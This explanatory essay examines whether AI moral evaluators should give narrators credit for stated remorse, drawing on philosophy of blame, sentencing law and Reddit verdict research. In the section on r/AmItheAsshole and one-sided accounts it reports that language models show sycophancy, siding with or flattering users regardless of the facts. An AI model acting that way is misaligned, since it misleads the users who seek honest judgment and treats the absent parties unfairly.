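# Should AI moral evaluators treat a narrator's stated remorse as evidence of lesser wrongdoing?

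## The question and the ideas it depends on

People tell AI models about things they have done to a friend, a partner or a colleague, and ask who was in the wrong. A model is an AI moral evaluator when someone asks it to say how wrong an act was or who is to blame. The narrator is the person who tells the model the story and whose conduct it judges. Some narrators add that they feel terrible about what they did. Whether the model should blame them less for that reason is partly a question about remorse, which philosophers and criminal courts have long argued over. It is also a question about evidence, because the model has only the narrator's word for it.

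An evaluator might receive three versions of a story that differ only at the end. Each begins, "I promised to collect a friend from hospital. I went to a party instead, and said my car had broken down." The first then adds "I feel awful about it", the second adds nothing, and the third adds "I'd do it again". Should the evaluator's verdicts differ, and if so, how?

The promise, the party, the lie and the friend's wait are the same in all three versions, which is the argument for giving them the same verdict. Still, a reader may well think worse of the narrator who would do it again, and that reader is not obviously mistaken.

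The version with no closing sentence is the baseline. It doesn't show that the narrator is indifferent, since a narrator may have strong feelings without mentioning them. An evaluator that judges "I feel awful about it" more leniently than the baseline is giving credit for remorse. If it treats those two alike and judges only "I'd do it again" more harshly, it is penalising defiance and giving no credit for remorse. The law makes the same distinction between mitigating factors, which lower a criminal sentence, and aggravating factors, which raise it.

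People also confuse two questions about a narrator's remorse. The first is whether remorse changes how much blame the act deserves, which would still be in question if the evaluator knew the remorse was real. The second is whether a statement of remorse is good evidence about the act or the person. Someone could think that remorse never changes what an act deserves and still find the narrator's statement informative.

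### Remorse and its neighbours

Remorse is pain at having done wrong, together with acceptance of responsibility and a wish to put it right. Stated remorse is the narrator's claim to feel remorse, whether or not it is sincere.

*What's done cannot be undone* (Cheema-Grubb, 2017), by an English High Court judge, uses a fuller definition from Hannah Maslen, who has written a book on remorse and sentencing. Under Maslen's definition, remorseful people painfully recognise that they have done something they consider morally wrong, and they blame themselves for it. They think mainly about the person they wronged and only secondarily about themselves. They want to atone, which will probably show in an apology or an attempt at repair, and they intend at least not to do it again. A remorseful narrator in the hospital story would keep thinking about the friend waiting to go home, want to own up about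 the car, and mean to keep the next promise. A narrator who says only "I feel awful about it" expresses the pain but none of the other parts of Maslen's definition.

Several emotions other than remorse can produce the same words. Regret is the broadest of them and need not be moral. In *Cousins of Regret*, the philosopher Morton gives the example of regretting that you never learned the saxophone as a teenager, even though you chose sport instead and it was a good choice. The hospital narrator might regret going to the party because it was dull.

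Guilt and shame are harder to separate. Psychologists usually distinguish them by what the feeling is about, and *When style meets strategy* gives the standard wording, "I did something bad" for guilt and "I am a bad person" for shame. A guilty narrator winces whenever the broken-down car comes up, while an ashamed one avoids anybody who was at the party. According to *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, guilt tends to push people towards repair or self-punishment, and shame towards withdrawal or working harder to be the person they want to be.

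Writers disagree about where guilt ends and remorse begins. Cheema-Grubb treats guilt as transient and tied to fear of the consequences for oneself, and reserves the term "remorse" for concern about the wrong itself. What the psychologists call guilt, which inclines people to repair the harm, looks much like what she calls remorse. Morton distinguishes the emotions by the point of view a person imagines. In shame, the person imagines an observer who finds the act less than admirable, and in guilt, an authority who condemns it. In remorse, the imagined point of view centres on what the act did to its victim. Morton's example is someone who helps a grateful friend to get an addictive drug and feels remorse when the friend later dies of an overdose. An ashamed person vows not to be in a position to get caught like that again, while a remorseful person vows to change their character. However,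 Morton doubts that any of these distinctions is very fundamental.

Agent-regret is the distress of someone who caused harm without being at fault. Bernard Williams, the philosopher who named it, described a lorry driver who hits and kills a child while driving carefully. Anyone who hears of the accident can regret that the child died, but as Wojtowicz explains in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, only the driver can regret having killed the child. If the driver had been drunk or speeding, he would have been at fault, and his distress would be called guilt. Suppose the car in the hospital story really had broken down. The narrator might still feel awful about the friend's long wait, and say so in exactly the same words, despite having done nothing wrong.

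An evaluator also cannot infer much from whether a narrator says "guilt" or "shame". *The Moralizing Effect* cites earlier research showing that laypeople tend not to distinguish consistently between the two words, and there is little reason to expect narrators to be more precise.

Stated remorse also differs from an apology. An apology is addressed to the person who was wronged, but the narrator is talking to the evaluator, and the friend in the story still believes the car broke down. A full apology admits responsibility: "I lied about the car. I was at a party, and I should have come for you." A partial apology expresses only sympathy or regret: "I'm so sorry you had to wait." A partial apology to this friend would help keep the lie going.

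Confessing is also different from feeling remorse. Cheema-Grubb makes this point about guilty pleas, which reduce the sentence in English courts whether or not the defendant feels remorse. Likewise, a narrator who would do it again has confessed to the evaluator as fully as one who feels awful.

### Five things an evaluator may be judging

An evaluator that answers "Was I wrong?" may be judging any of five things, and remorse may be relevant to only some of them.

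Wrongness is how far an act breaks a moral requirement, whatever anyone feels about it later. The hospital narrator broke a promise to someone who was relying on it, and then lied. Blameworthiness is how much blame a person deserves for the act, given what they knew, intended and could control. The two can easily differ. If the narrator had written down the wrong day by mistake, they would still have broken the promise and left their friend stranded, but they would deserve much less blame.

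Character is what the narrator is like over time, including whether they treated a friend this way once or usually treat friends this way. The risk of repetition is how likely the narrator is to break the next promise. It overlaps with character but is distinct, since a selfish person may never again get the chance to leave someone at a hospital, and a kind but disorganised one may let people down every month. The last idea is the response the narrator should now get, which might be reproach, forgiveness, or advice to tell the friend the truth.

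Remorse comes after the act, so it is hard to see how it could change how wrong the act was. It is a better reason for a gentler response, because a person who already sees what they did has less need of a lecture. Whether remorseful people have better character or are less likely to repeat the act is a factual question that would need to be tested. Philosophers disagree about whether remorse makes a person less blameworthy.

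Susan Bandes, a legal scholar who studies emotion in law, makes a similar distinction about punishment in a radio interview, WPR's *Should Judges And Juries Look For Remorse?*. She argues that if the aim is to punish people for what they did, how they feel afterwards is not necessarily relevant, and that remorse has no obvious place in deterrence. She finds it most relevant to rehabilitation. Courts do consider remorse, but under the English guidelines that Cheema-Grubb describes, they judge how serious the offence was by culpability and harm, and treat remorse as personal mitigation.

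Users rarely say which of the five they want judged. "Am I a terrible friend?" is about character, and "What do I do now?" is about the response. An evaluator that answers a different question from the one the user asked will look too soft or too harsh, even if its view of the act is sound.

### Where people use AI moral evaluators

Most of the evidence concerns people seeking advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that people sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations. Of those, 12% were about relationships. Requests for a verdict on blame make up an unknown share of that total. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI, according to a figure cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng,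 Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Models seldom refuse such requests. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models, all now superseded, 690 simulated requests about low-stakes quarrels, like one over wearing a dirty T-shirt to a nephew's birthday party. No model refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often offered perspectives and suggestions without one. Ayad and Mitra consider this compliance a problem. They argue that a moral judgment applies values a person develops over a life among other people, so a user who asks a model for one is already treating it as human.

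Organisations use models as judges too, although in the best-documented cases the models don't judge whether people are morally to blame. As part of training, Anthropic has one instance of Claude grade the advice another instance gives in made-up relationship scenarios. AAA-ICDR (2025), an American arbitration body, offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The arbitrator rules on legal claims under human oversight.

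### r/AmItheAsshole

Before chatbots, many people took these questions to r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on the website Reddit that opened in 2013 and had 24.5 million members by August 2026. A poster describes a conflict and asks who was at fault. Commenters answer with one of five labels, whose meanings Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) set out in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*:

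- YTA ("You're the Asshole"): the poster is at fault and the other party is not.
- NTA ("Not the Asshole"): the other party is at fault and the poster is not.
- NAH ("No Assholes Here"): neither is at fault.
- ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here"): both are at fault.
- INFO: the post does not contain enough information to decide.

Readers vote comments up or down, and the label in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official verdict.

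The forum appeals to researchers because it offers naturalistic dilemmas and structured verdicts, as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) note in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, and because every post comes with a human answer to compare with the model's. Researchers can also use the posts for paired tests, in which they give a model two versions of a story that differ in one feature and compare its verdicts. The hospital story is a paired test with a third version. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) found that a narrator's remorse raised the acceptability ratings models gave.

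Agreement with the forum's verdicts is a weak test of a model, however. In the 10,826 posts that Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected, Redditors returned NTA 76.4% of the time and YTA only 17%, so a model that cleared every narrator would agree with the crowd on about three posts in four. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using 2,000 posts that the crowd had judged YTA. Models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of them. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with or flatter the user regardless of the facts. A model can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. In the researchers' example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". A model could flatter a remorseful narrator in the same way.

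Models also disagree with each other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen reproduce one post, chosen partly because it split opinion, in which the poster refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for a socially anxious 18-year-old sister. Seven models, all now old, used four of the five labels between them. Most weighed supporting the sister against helping her grow. The top Reddit commenter ruled YTA, based entirely on what the sister needed to buy.

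The labels are also ambiguous. Their definitions concern fault, but "asshole" is a word for a kind of person, so a YTA can express a view of the act, of the poster's blameworthiness or of the poster's character. If a sentence of remorse moves a model from YTA to NAH, the label alone doesn't show which of those views has changed. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) does separate feelings from acts. It uses a model titled "AITA Verdict Judge" to label the verdict that another model's advice implies about the narrator. Under its instructions, telling narrators they were not wrong to feel disappointed does not clear them if they asked about doing something and the advice was not to do it.

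### One side of the story

The evaluator never hears from the friend in the hospital. It ordinarily has only one party's written account, without facial expressions or tone of voice, and cannot check with a third person. Models "cannot interrogate missing context", as van Nuenen and Sachdeva put it, and judge a dilemma as the narrator presents it. A chatbot can ask a follow-up question, but the answer comes from the same narrator. Anthropic found cases where Claude had only the user's account and agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong. It also found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall.

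The narrator supplies both the account of the act and the claim to feel awful about it, and the evaluator can usually check neither. The claim's value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If narrators who would keep their next promise and narrators who would break it write "I feel awful about it" equally often, the ratio is one, and reading those words should not change the evaluator's forecast. The more the two groups differ in how often they write it, the more the forecast should change.

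## Whether remorse can reduce the blame a past act deserves

Even with proof that the hospital narrator's remorse was real, an evaluator would have to decide whether a narrator who feels awful deserves less blame for abandoning the friend than one who feels nothing.

### The fixed-past argument

The case for saying no is short:

1. How much blame a person deserves for an act depends only on the act and on what the person knew, intended and could control at the time.
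2. Nothing that happens later can change those facts.
3. Remorse comes later.
4. So remorse cannot change how much blame the person deserves for the act.

In *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness*, Khoury quotes several philosophers who rely on the point that repentance doesn't change the fact that the wrongdoer committed the act. John Kekes imagines a man called Bent who gets his colleague Straight fired in order to win a promotion. However much Bent repents, he still got Straight fired, and Kekes thinks this makes Straight's blame reasonable. Oliver Hallich argues that a remorseful rapist is still the person who committed the rape, so nobody should take talk of his "moral rebirth" literally.

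The third premise has an exception, because remorse sometimes arrives while the wrong is still going on. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who otherwise opposes lighter sentences for remorse, allows that "immediate repentance" can make a crime itself less serious. This may be because repentance that early can become part of what the person does. A narrator who felt a pang ten minutes into the party, called the friend to confess and drove to the hospital would have done something less bad than the narrator in the story, who stayed at the party. Later remorse might still be evidence of what the narrator was thinking at the time, but it doesn't change what they were thinking.

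Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. Khoury and Matheson accept it in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (2018), but argue that less follows from it than people suppose. Someone who was a fast swimmer at 20 may be a slow one at 70, though it will always be true that they were fast at 20. Similarly, it will always be true that the narrator deserved a certain amount of blame on the night of the party, but that doesn't settle how much they deserve now.

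The remaining question is whether the first premise is right to say "only". Someone who thinks blame can shrink may agree that the act and the state of mind behind it determine how much blame a person deserves at first, but they deny that these alone determine how much the person deserves later.

Clarke argues in *Still Guilty* (2022) that wrongdoers remain worthy of blame permanently. A person who is guilty of an offence stays guilty of it, just as a convict who has served the full sentence is still guilty of the crime. On Clarke's account, being guilty of something means being culpable for it, which means being to blame for it and therefore worthy of blame.

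Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, replies that these words all mean the same thing, so the argument restates its conclusion. He also thinks that what makes people blameworthy need not keep them blameworthy. It makes sense to fear a bear charging at you with sharp claws, but not after it has lost its limbs and teeth, even though it was dangerous before. Clarke (2025), in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, answers that Matheson left out the key premise, that guilt doesn't expire. Nobody can truthfully say that they used to be guilty of a particular theft and no longer are.

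Clarke seems right about the word "guilty", but the step from being guilty to being worthy of blame is weaker. Carlsson, in *Deserved Guilt and Blameworthiness over Time* (2022), grants that guilt is permanent but points out that it would still be wrong to keep a prisoner locked up after the sentence ends. Deserved blame might end in the same way. Clarke rejects the comparison because blaming isn't punishing. Blaming someone means holding an act against them, and people blame even the dead, whom nobody can punish.

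### Whether blame fades as the person changes

Khoury and Matheson think that blame can fade because people change. Their main example is Leon, who drinks from a well that lets people live for centuries. At 30 he is a ruthless conquistador and massacres the inhabitants of an island. By 530 he has the character of a saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the beliefs or desires that led to it. He is still Leon, because he changed gradually, but Khoury and Matheson find it hard to believe that he still deserves blame for the massacre. They hold that blaming people partly means attributing a flaw to them as they are now, and Leon at 530 has no such flaw. How much blame someone deserves later therefore depends on how much of the relevant psychology survives. They give no formula for this and leave open which beliefs and desires count.

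Khoury and Matheson think a change in psychology lowers blame, and they treat apologies and good works only as evidence of that change, so their view helps a remorseful narrator less than it might appear to. A narrator could feel sincere remorse the morning after the party and still have every trait that led them to stay there. Another could forget the evening, slowly become more considerate, and deserve less blame without ever feeling remorse.

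Carlsson finds the theory too lenient on someone who takes a pill to remove the flaw purely to avoid blame, since that person would no longer count as blameworthy. Carlsson also finds it too harsh on someone who feels guilty, tries hard to reform and asks for forgiveness, but gets no credit if the flaw persists. Clarke objects that Leon does have a serious flaw, since he has committed mass murder. He also argues that if death is the end of a person, the dead have no psychology left, so the theory implies that Hitler is not now blameworthy for anything. Matheson answers that we can think back to Hitler as he was and blame him as he was then. That may make sense of blaming the dead, but it doesn't address Carlsson's pill case.

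### Whether remorse is part of what a wrongdoer deserves

In Carlsson's own theory, remorse itself lowers the blame. He proposes that to be blameworthy for something is to deserve to feel guilty for it, so a narrator who has felt all the guilt they deserved is no longer blameworthy. By guilt he means the pain of recognising that you have done wrong, which is also the core of remorse. Other kinds of suffering don't count, so a narrator who is miserable only because mutual friends found out and are being cold has felt none of the guilt they deserve.

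Carlsson supports his view mainly by comparing two people who commit equally serious wrongs with the same knowledge, control and ill will. One later feels guilty and the other doesn't. They were equally blameworthy when they acted, but Carlsson thinks the one who felt guilty is now less so. Anyone who accepts the fixed-past argument has to say they are still equally blameworthy. Douglas Portmore, whose view Carlsson and Clarke both discuss, reaches a similar result to Carlsson's. According to Portmore, to blame people is partly to see them as not yet having suffered all the guilt, regret and remorse they deserve, so blame misrepresents them once they have.

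Neither theory implies that a little remorse is enough. In one of Carlsson's cases, Tom cheats on his wife Mary, feels guilty the next morning and apologises. Mary goes on blaming him for a long time, and Carlsson thinks that may be appropriate. A broken promise about a lift calls for less guilt than adultery, but Carlsson doesn't give a way to measure how much less. So even an evaluator that accepted his theory and knew the narrator's remorse was real could not tell from "I feel awful about it" how much blame the narrator still deserved.

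Clarke's main objection again concerns the dead. If they no longer exist, they can't suffer and so can't deserve to, yet he thinks many of them are still blameworthy. Fazeli's University of Gothenburg dissertation presents a version of the view that avoids this objection. In that version, wrongdoers stop being blameworthy when they have received the harm they deserve, and those who die before then remain blameworthy.

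Clarke also compares blame with praise. We can go on praising Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, without asking how much she enjoyed being praised in her lifetime. Her praiseworthiness doesn't diminish, which suggests that blameworthiness doesn't either. But Carlsson ties blameworthiness to deserving something painful, so he could reply that a person can have suffered enough, while admiration has no comparable limit.

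### Whether the remorseful person has already taken in the message

Other philosophers think of blame as one side of an exchange with the wrongdoer. Jeffrie Murphy holds that a wrong conveys contempt for its victim, and that wrongdoers who repent withdraw that message and join the victim in condemning what they did. Pamela Hieronymi sees resentment as a protest against the wrong's implicit claim that it is acceptable to treat the victim this way. On her view, nothing is left to protest once the wrongdoer sincerely takes that claim back. David Shoemaker sees blame as an angry request for acknowledgement, which wrongdoers meet by feeling remorse. For him, remorse involves going over what they did from the victim's point of view and being pained by it.

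These accounts fit ordinary quarrels well. If the friend says "you left me sitting there for hours" and the narrator answers "I did, and then I lied to you about it", there is less point in the friend saying it again. But Leo Zaibert objects that Murphy never explains why repentance should have this effect, and calls its supposed power "quasi-magical". Carlsson argues that a wrongdoer could meet Hieronymi's conditions by calmly retracting the claim and promising not to repeat the wrong, without feeling any pain. He also objects that Shoemaker's account would end blame as soon as the wrongdoer truly grasps what they did, which is usually when apologising and making amends begin.

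Even if these accounts are right, they give little reason to reduce the blame of a narrator who has confessed only to an AI model. If remorse reduces blame by answering the victim, it has to reach the victim, and the friend has received neither a retraction nor an acknowledgement.

### Less blameworthy, or just not worth blaming further

Carlsson's comparison of the two wrongdoers is persuasive, and Clarke has to explain why to keep his view that blameworthiness is permanent. He does it by separating whether a person is worthy of blame from whether anyone should go on blaming them. Remorse can soften our hearts and give us hope that the person will do better. Someone who blames a wrongdoer as much as ever, even after the wrongdoer has felt remorse, apologised, made amends and won their victim's forgiveness, shows what Clarke calls "a meanness of spirit". On this view, the blamer is too harsh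 but isn't mistaken about how blameworthy the person is.

Clarke borrows an example from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch. Ten-year-old Megan lets her ball roll into the flowerbed of her neighbour, Mr Anderson, who screams at her. Thirty years later, it would be unreasonable for Megan to resent him as much as she did that day, even if he has never apologised. Clarke argues that her resentment can reasonably fade without Anderson becoming any less blameworthy. If so, people can reasonably blame someone less over time even though that person deserves as much blame as before.

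Matheson replies with the example of a thief who has apologised, compensated the victim and reformed, and whom the victim has forgiven. He argues that if she is still blameworthy, some form of blame must still fit her, and he can't find one. She has made the amends she owed, so nobody can demand more. She is trustworthy again, so neither distrust nor disappointment fits. He argues that if these milder forms of blame don't fit her, anger can't either.

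Clarke admits that this is a forceful challenge. He suggests that someone other than the victim, who knows about the theft and the redemption but has not yet confronted the thief, might still hold the theft against her without making a mistake. This is most plausible for someone close to the victim. It is harder to see what a stranger, let alone an AI model, would still have to settle with her.

Forgiveness raises a problem for Matheson too, because victims can forgive only people who are to blame. If remorse and amends had already ended the thief's blameworthiness, her victim would have nothing left to forgive. Matheson suggests that forgiveness itself might be the last step in ending the thief's blameworthiness. Clarke objects that one person's forgiveness would then make everyone else's blame mistaken.

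Neither side has won this argument, but it matters less than its length suggests, because Clarke and Matheson agree that the thief did wrong and was to blame when she did it. They also agree that people should now blame her less, or not at all.

### Remorse in sentencing

Courts can't leave this question open, because judges have to set a specific sentence. In a 2012 survey of the English Crown Court, which Maslen cites in a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, remorse was the most common mitigating factor for six of the eight kinds of offence. Maslen finds it striking that such an influential factor has so little explicit justification.

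In "Feeling Sorry? – Tell Someone Who Cares" (2001), Bagaric and Amarasekara argue that courts should stop reducing sentences for remorse because the practice lacks adequate support in legal doctrine. They add that remorse is only what a wrongdoer ought to feel, and so doesn't earn a reward. Tudor replies in *The Relevance of Remorse in Sentencing* (2005) that they considered too few of the possible justifications. Ward's "Sentencing Without Remorse" (2006) also criticizes the practice.

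Tudor (2008), in *Why Should Remorse be a Mitigating Factor in Sentencing?*, defends the principle that a judge who is satisfied that an offender's remorse is genuine must always consider reducing the sentence, and should normally do so. To find the best reason for this principle, he examines four, which he calls redundancy, inducement, reward and recognition.

The redundancy argument is that remorse has already achieved part of what punishment is meant to achieve. This makes some sense if punishment is meant to stop the offender from reoffending, although Tudor found no firm evidence that remorse has that effect. It makes less sense if punishment is meant to give offenders what they deserve. Remorse is suffering that comes from within, while punishment imposes suffering from outside, and Tudor doesn't think one can replace the other. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply Carlsson's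 theory to sentencing, though Carlsson himself is writing about blame.

Tudor also doubts that judges could calculate the reduction. Suppose a judge takes 15 months off a 30-month sentence because a remorseful offender no longer needs deterring or locking up. The judge seems to be assuming that exactly 15 of the months served those purposes. Tudor thinks the whole sentence serves all of its aims together, rather than separate parts serving separate aims.

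The inducement argument is that offering shorter sentences will encourage offenders to feel remorse. Tudor thinks this is self-defeating, because anyone who comes to feel something only to get a shorter sentence is not feeling remorse. Guilty pleas are different, since a plea saves the court a trial whatever the motive.

According to the reward argument, remorse is good and so deserves something good in return. Bagaric and Amarasekara object that remorse is only what a wrongdoer ought to feel. Tudor replies that we often reward people for doing what they ought to do, such as rescuing a drowning infant from a duck pond. He still rejects the argument, because congratulation is the wrong tone to take with someone who is facing up to a serious wrong, and a truly remorseful offender would wonder what there was to celebrate.

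Tudor prefers an argument from recognition. He imagines one person reproaching another, who listens, accepts the reproach and sincerely apologises. A decent person would then soften her voice or choose milder words. She might keep discussing what happened, but with someone who now sees it too. If she carried on exactly as before, she would be haranguing the other person, "even if everything she said continued to be true". Tudor regards a sentence as an official reproach, so he thinks it should soften in the same way. He argues that remorseful offenders are changing how they see themselves, and that a court that ignores this treats them as people they no longer are. He considers this a serious wrong in itself.

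Duff is Tudor's most searching critic because he also thinks of punishment as a form of communication. He argues that a court censures the offender for the crime, so the severity of the sentence should match the seriousness of the crime. Nothing the offender feels later can change that, apart from the immediate repentance already mentioned. Probation officers and prison staff may well speak differently to someone who is remorseful, but a liberal state should not pry into a citizen's moral feelings to set a sentence. Duff also regards the sentence as a formal apology that the offender makes by undergoing it, and a remorseful offender has no less to apologise for than an unremorseful one.

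Tudor concedes that the remorseful offender has just as much to apologise for, but says the offender has already begun apologising and so has less left to do. He also replies more broadly that what we say to people should depend on whom we are talking to as well as on the subject. He therefore thinks a court may consider a change in the offender that bears directly on the crime. Whether this answers Duff depends on how far a court should behave like a person in a conversation. The objection about prying has much less force against an evaluator whose user has volunteered their feelings and asked for an opinion.

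Even if Tudor is right about recognition, his argument may not justify the way courts reduce sentences for remorse. He writes about genuine, clear-sighted remorse and sets aside the difficulty of proving it. A judge would have to establish that the offender feels remorse, that it concerns the wrong itself, and that it is deep enough to warrant a particular reduction. If judges can't do this reliably, they could impose unjust sentences even if the principle is sound.

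In her Oxford doctoral thesis, Maslen (2011) defends lighter sentences for remorseful offenders within a broadly retributive theory, which holds that punishment should give offenders what they deserve. But she rejects the idea that remorse is itself part of what they deserve. In her book, *Remorse, Penal Theory and Sentencing*, she also considers whether some offences or offenders should be ineligible for the reduction.

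A judge can give a lighter sentence for remorse without having to give a heavier one for its absence. Tudor's baseline is the sentence a judge would give knowing only the facts that established guilt. Proof of remorse should normally lower that sentence, but proof of its absence need not raise it, because people lack remorse for very different reasons. One defendant may gloat over the crime, while another may feel no remorse because they are innocent. In the hospital story, an evaluator could follow Tudor by judging the narrator less harshly for saying "I feel awful about it" without automatically judging the narrator more harshly for saying "I'd do it again". It would first need to know why the narrator would do it again.

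### What the defences support

Almost none of these writers defends the claim that remorse makes the act less wrong. Duff is the exception, but only for immediate repentance, when the remorse comes early enough to bear on the offence itself. In Tudor's account, someone reproaching a wrongdoer speaks more gently once the wrongdoer shows remorse, but everything she said about the act remains true.

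More philosophers would say that the remorseful person deserves less blame now. Carlsson and Portmore say this most directly, because they think feeling guilt or remorse uses up the blame a person deserves. Shoemaker agrees if the remorse fully acknowledges what the victim went through, and Hieronymi's account of resentment can support a similar view about a wrongdoer who takes back the wrong. Khoury and Matheson agree only if the person has really changed. Tudor also says that remorse lowers an offender's "present blameworthiness", or how much reproach they deserve today for what they did then. He considers a lighter sentence just, whereas the philosopher John Tasioulas would call it mercy. But Tudor's argument is about how a court should speak to the offender, so it mainly supports a gentler response.

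Clarke denies that remorse makes anyone less blameworthy, but he too recommends blaming a remorseful person less. An evaluator can therefore be kinder to a remorseful narrator without deciding whether blameworthiness lasts forever, though it would have to decide that before telling the narrator that they now deserve less blame. On nearly all of these views, the narrator's remorse does not make breaking the promise or lying about the car any less wrong.

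## What a statement of remorse is evidence of

Remorse can't change what the narrator did on the night of the party, but it might be evidence of what happened, as smoke is evidence of fire. Suppose for now that narrators who say they feel awful really do. If some of them were pretending, the gaps between the percentages below would probably shrink. From the remorse, the evaluator could infer that the narrator meant no harm, which favours leniency, but it could also infer that the narrator did something wrong, which gives no reason for leniency.

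### Two opposite inferences

The hospital story is too explicit to show either inference, so here is a vaguer one: "I was supposed to collect a friend from hospital and I never turned up. I feel awful about it." The narrator may have mixed up the days, or may have been annoyed with the friend and deliberately stayed at home. People who forget a friend they care about are usually upset when they realise, whereas people who slight a friend on purpose have often decided that the friend deserved it. The remorse therefore makes a careless lapse more likely.

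How far a statement of remorse should shift an evaluator's judgment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely people are to voice remorse after a careless lapse than after a deliberate slight. Suppose 70% of people who lapsed carelessly would voice remorse, and 35% of people who slighted a friend deliberately would. These percentages, like all the others in the worked examples here, are invented. The ratio is two, so an evaluator that began with even odds should now think a careless lapse twice as likely as a deliberate slight, which gives the careless lapse a probability of 67%.

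Suppose the narrator writes only, "My friend waited three hours at the hospital for a lift, and I feel awful about it." The narrator may have promised to come and forgotten, the friend may never have asked, or the car may have broken down. The narrator knows which of these happened and the evaluator doesn't, so the remorse works as an admission by the person who knows the facts best. *‘Drugs That Make You Feel Bad’*, a paper on remorse and sentencing, lists the beliefs that remorse involves: that you performed the act, that it affected someone else, that it significantly wronged that person, and that you are to blame for it. If 60% of wrongdoers and 20% of blameless people would voice remorse, a wrongdoer is three times as likely to voice it, so hearing it raises a 50% probability of wrongdoing to 75%.

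Both inferences can apply to the same statement. The table shows 140 hypothetical narrators whose stories are equally vague, using the same percentages as before. The last column gives the blame each kind of narrator deserves, from 0 to 10.

| What the narrator did | Narrators | Number who voice remorse | Blame deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 70 | 14 | 0 |
| Lapsed carelessly | 50 | 35 | 4 |
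| Slighted the friend deliberately | 20 | 7 | 10 |

Before the evaluator reads anything about feelings, its best estimate is the average for all 140 narrators, about 2.9. The average for the 56 who voice remorse is 3.75. Remorse raises the estimate because it makes it less likely that the narrator did nothing wrong. But if the evaluator already knows that the narrator did wrong, only the bottom two rows matter, and there remorse lowers the average from about 5.7 to 5. So the same sentence can count for or against the narrator, depending on whether the rest of the story already shows that the narrator did wrong.

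The arithmetic also affects narrators who don't mention their feelings. If 70% of careless people and 35% of deliberate ones would voice remorse, then 30% and 65% would not, and silence should lower the probability of a careless lapse from 50% to 32%. Tudor thinks a judge can reduce a sentence for remorse without increasing it for the lack of remorse. An evaluator weighing evidence can't do the same, because if a statement counts in the narrator's favour, its absence has to count at least slightly against them. The size of this effect depends on how often people volunteer their feelings. If only 10% of careless narrators and 5% of deliberate ones did so, careless narrators would still be twice as likely to voice remorse, but silence would lower the probability of a careless lapse only from 50% to 49%.

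### When the story has already settled the question

A wet umbrella in the hall is evidence that it is raining, but it adds nothing for someone who is looking out of the window. The view screens off the umbrella. More generally, a fact F screens off evidence E from a hypothesis H when P(H | F and E) = P(H | F).

In the hospital story, the narrator's lie serves the same purpose as the window. The narrator knew the friend was expecting them, went to a party instead and covered it up with a lie about a broken-down car, which rules out a careless lapse. The evaluator also doesn't need an admission that something wrong happened, because the narrator has already described it. That leaves only the bottom row of the table, where the average is the same with or without remorse. The evaluator has little reason to doubt that the narrator lied, since people seldom invent details that make them look bad.

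A few facts about the act may still be missing, such as whether the narrator knew that the friend had no other way home. A direct question would settle those better than a statement of feeling. Knowing about the lie also leaves open whether the narrator would do the same thing next month, and remorse might bear on that.

*The 'emotional defendant effect'* (Van Doorn and Kunst, 2025) reviews 32 experiments on how a defendant's emotions affect verdicts and sentences. In one of them, a mock-jury experiment by Appleby and colleagues, 141 psychology students judged a murder case. Some read a confession that included remorse, an apology to the victim's family and a promise never to do it again. These additions made no significant difference to the verdicts, but 95% of participants across all the versions voted guilty, so there was hardly any room for a difference.

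In *The influence of remorse, intent and attitudes toward sex offenders*, Hogue gave 50 professionals who work with sexual offenders or their victims a short account of a rape. The account described the rape as planned or spontaneous, and the rapist as remorseful or unremorseful. Participants blamed the rapist more, and thought he deserved more punishment, when he had planned the rape. According to van Doorn and Kunst, his remorse had no significant effect on whether they would convict him or send him to prison. This is what one would expect if remorse added no further evidence once the motive was stated. But only a dozen or so people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

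People don't reliably ignore remorse even when asked to. In another experiment in the review, Leys and colleagues told 99 psychology students about a robber who did or did not feel guilty, and instructed some of them to suppress what they had learned about his emotions. Participants favoured a milder penalty for the robber who felt guilty, and the instruction did not significantly change this preference.

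### When remorse is misplaced or self-interested

Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child while driving carefully, shows why it is hard to infer wrongdoing from remorse. If almost every driver who kills a child is deeply distressed, whether they were careful or careless, the likelihood ratio is close to one and the distress is little evidence of how he drove. To find that out, the evaluator should ask about his speed and his brakes.

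The driver who says "I feel so guilty" may not be admitting wrongdoing. The philosophical paper *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* argues that people can feel guilty merely for having caused something bad. On its account, guilt involves a sense that part of oneself is implicated in what happened. The driver might therefore feel guilty while believing, correctly, that he did nothing wrong.

A narrator's distress may reveal something about their character. *"False positive" emotions, responsibility, and moral character* (Anderson, 2021) reports six studies of guilt over accidents, such as spilling coffee on someone. Observers rated people who felt guilty as better people than those who felt no guilt, and as less likely to commit moral offences. Observers were also more willing to trust them in a trust game. These impressions may be partly accurate, because people who expected to feel guilty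 about accidents tended to score lower on a psychopathy scale. However, those people were predicting their guilt, not feeling it.

Observers also rated the guilty-feeling person as less blameworthy for the accident. This is harder to justify, since there is no blame to reduce when nobody could have controlled the accident. Perhaps the guilt reassured observers that it really was an accident, or perhaps they just liked the person more and so blamed them less.

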